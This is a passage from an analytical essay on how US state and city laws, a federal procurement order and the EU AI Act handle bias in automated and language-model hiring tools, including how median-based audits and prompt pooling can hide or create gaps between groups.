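Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

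scoring rate = share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, and may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover religion, so the employer who wants to know about religious applicants would learn nothing about them from the required audit. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff could then cite the figure in a claim under Title VII or state law.

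Measuring at the median can hide a gap that appears at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, about 12.2% of group A and 7.8% of group B get an interview, and the ratio is 0.64. The published ratio, measured at the median, would meet the four-fifths rule, but the employer's interview decisions would not.

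Measuring scores against the median helps when a model is unstable, because a prompt that adds a point to every score also raises the median by a point and leaves the ratio unchanged. But this works only when every applicant is scored with the same prompt. Suppose a lenient prompt puts 70% of each group above the overall median and a strict one puts 30% of each group above it. If 700 members of group A and 300 of group B are scored with the lenient prompt, and 300 of A and 700 of B with the strict one, the scoring rates are 58% for A and 42% for B. The ratio is 0.72, although the two groups have equal rates under each prompt.

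That figure reflects a real harm if the employer ranks all applicants on one list, because group B is then worse off. If each recruiter ranks only applicants scored with the same prompt, the gap is an artefact of pooling. Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to record which prompt produced which score, so a reader of the published summary could not tell which case applies.

Auditors normally use historical data from the tool's actual use, though in some circumstances they may use other employers' data or test data. Historical data is a reasonable starting point because it includes the prompts recruiters actually used, in their real proportions. But the auditor does not have to analyze the prompts separately, report an uncertainty interval for the ratio, or repeat the audit if the model changes within the year. Pooling can conceal failures, as in the pymetrics records, where a tool with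 an acceptable overall ratio failed at dozens of individual positions.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that its recruiters always make the final decision and publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

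The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Applicants have little basis for a complaint if they never learn that software scored them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The fine for a first violation is up to $500, which may be less than the cost of the audit.

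### Colorado and the states that test for effects

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The legislature postponed that law and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no such duty. The new law is mainly about transparency. It gives people notice that an automated system is involved in an important decision, an explanation if the decision goes against them, and a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

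These rights may be valuable to a rejected applicant, but they do not produce a selection rate. Each explanation concerns one person, and a gap between groups is visible only across many decisions. An explanation may also be unreliable if the decision depended on the prompt. An applicant could learn that the model rated their evidence of initiative too low, but not that the rating would have been high enough on a longer scale. The repeal removes the duty to look for discrimination in advance, but Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws still impose liability for discrimination proved afterwards.

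In December 2025, the Trump administration attacked the original Colorado law in an executive order on state AI regulation, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That can happen if a developer adjusts scores until the groups match, but it isn't inevitable. Laufer and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes find a model with a smaller gap between groups and no loss of performance.

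California, Illinois and New Jersey regulate the effects themselves. California's employment rules for automated decision systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested counts as evidence in court, as do the quality, scope and recency of the tests, their results, and the employer's response.

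This gives California employers a reason to audit that they no longer have under the federal opinion. The choice of prompts could also matter more under these rules than under any others in the United States. A plaintiff could argue that a test of one prompt was narrow in scope if recruiters used ten, or that a test from before a model update was no longer recent. Employers cannot know how much weight a court will give such arguments, because the rules contain no margin, sample size or list of formats.

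Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for such groups and requires them to tell employees that they are using AI. New Jersey adopted general rules on disparate impact in December 2025, which cover automated tools in employment, housing, lending and other areas. Neither state prescribes a single statistic, so an auditor has to choose between an impact ratio, a significance test and an equivalence test, and defend that choice.

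All three states protect religion, so the employer with the cover-letter tool has more reason to test for a religious gap under their laws than under New York City's. If courts in these states follow the reasoning in *Teal*, they would not accept a good average as a complete answer when one recruiter's prompt excluded qualified people.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

One set of federal rules applies directly to the values in a model's answers. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires that developers not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements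 into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the two principles. Agencies must write both into their contracts for language models and obtain certain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. Users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for more, such as details of the vendor's evaluations or system prompt. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

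Compliance therefore depends mainly on documents and complaints. The budget office did not specify a benchmark or a maximum acceptable lean, and the survey experiments suggest that any simple standard would be unreliable. An agency and a vendor could each test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions about its neutrality if they used different scales or ordered the options differently.

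There is also no agreed standard of neutrality. A model that always picks the middle answer is still closer to some groups' views than to others', and a model that refuses controversial questions gives no answers to measure. An agency could at least compare how a model handles matched requests from opposite sides, such as arguments for and against the same policy, under many wordings. This would test even-handedness without requiring anyone to decide which opinion is neutral.

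The word "intentionally" is also a difficulty, because testing outputs can show that a model leans in some direction but not whether its developer meant it to. The lean could come from the training text, as it partly did in the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. Training records and system prompts are better evidence of intent, so the budget office has good reason to ask for documents.

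Neutral opinions also do not guarantee equal treatment. A vendor who instructs a hiring model not to discriminate may worry that a critic will call the instruction ideological. The vendor can reduce that risk by putting the instruction where the agency can read it, because the order makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems were due to meet the Act's main requirements from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Existing law on indirect discrimination still applies, so an employer can already be liable for a biased tool, although the Act does not yet require the employer to document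 a search for bias.

Article 10 will require providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion, under strict safeguards, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That would help auditors, who often lack this information. The technical documentation must also describe the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated and signed test reports.

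The Act leaves the choice of metric to technical standards and the provider's own judgement, and it contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A provider could report a gap in selection rates, a gap in error rates or both, and these can lead to different conclusions, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

Article 15 bears on prompt variation because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. For a language model, this most naturally means that a provider should check whether harmless rewording of a prompt changes the model's decisions. But a provider could pass such a check by showing that average accuracy stays the same across prompts, even if the gap between groups changes. To cover unequal effects, the provider would have to combine the two duties and measure the gap under each prompt, which no provision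 explicitly requires.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer that buys access to an ordinary chatbot and prompts it to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for the bias examination, the documentation and the robustness of the resulting system.
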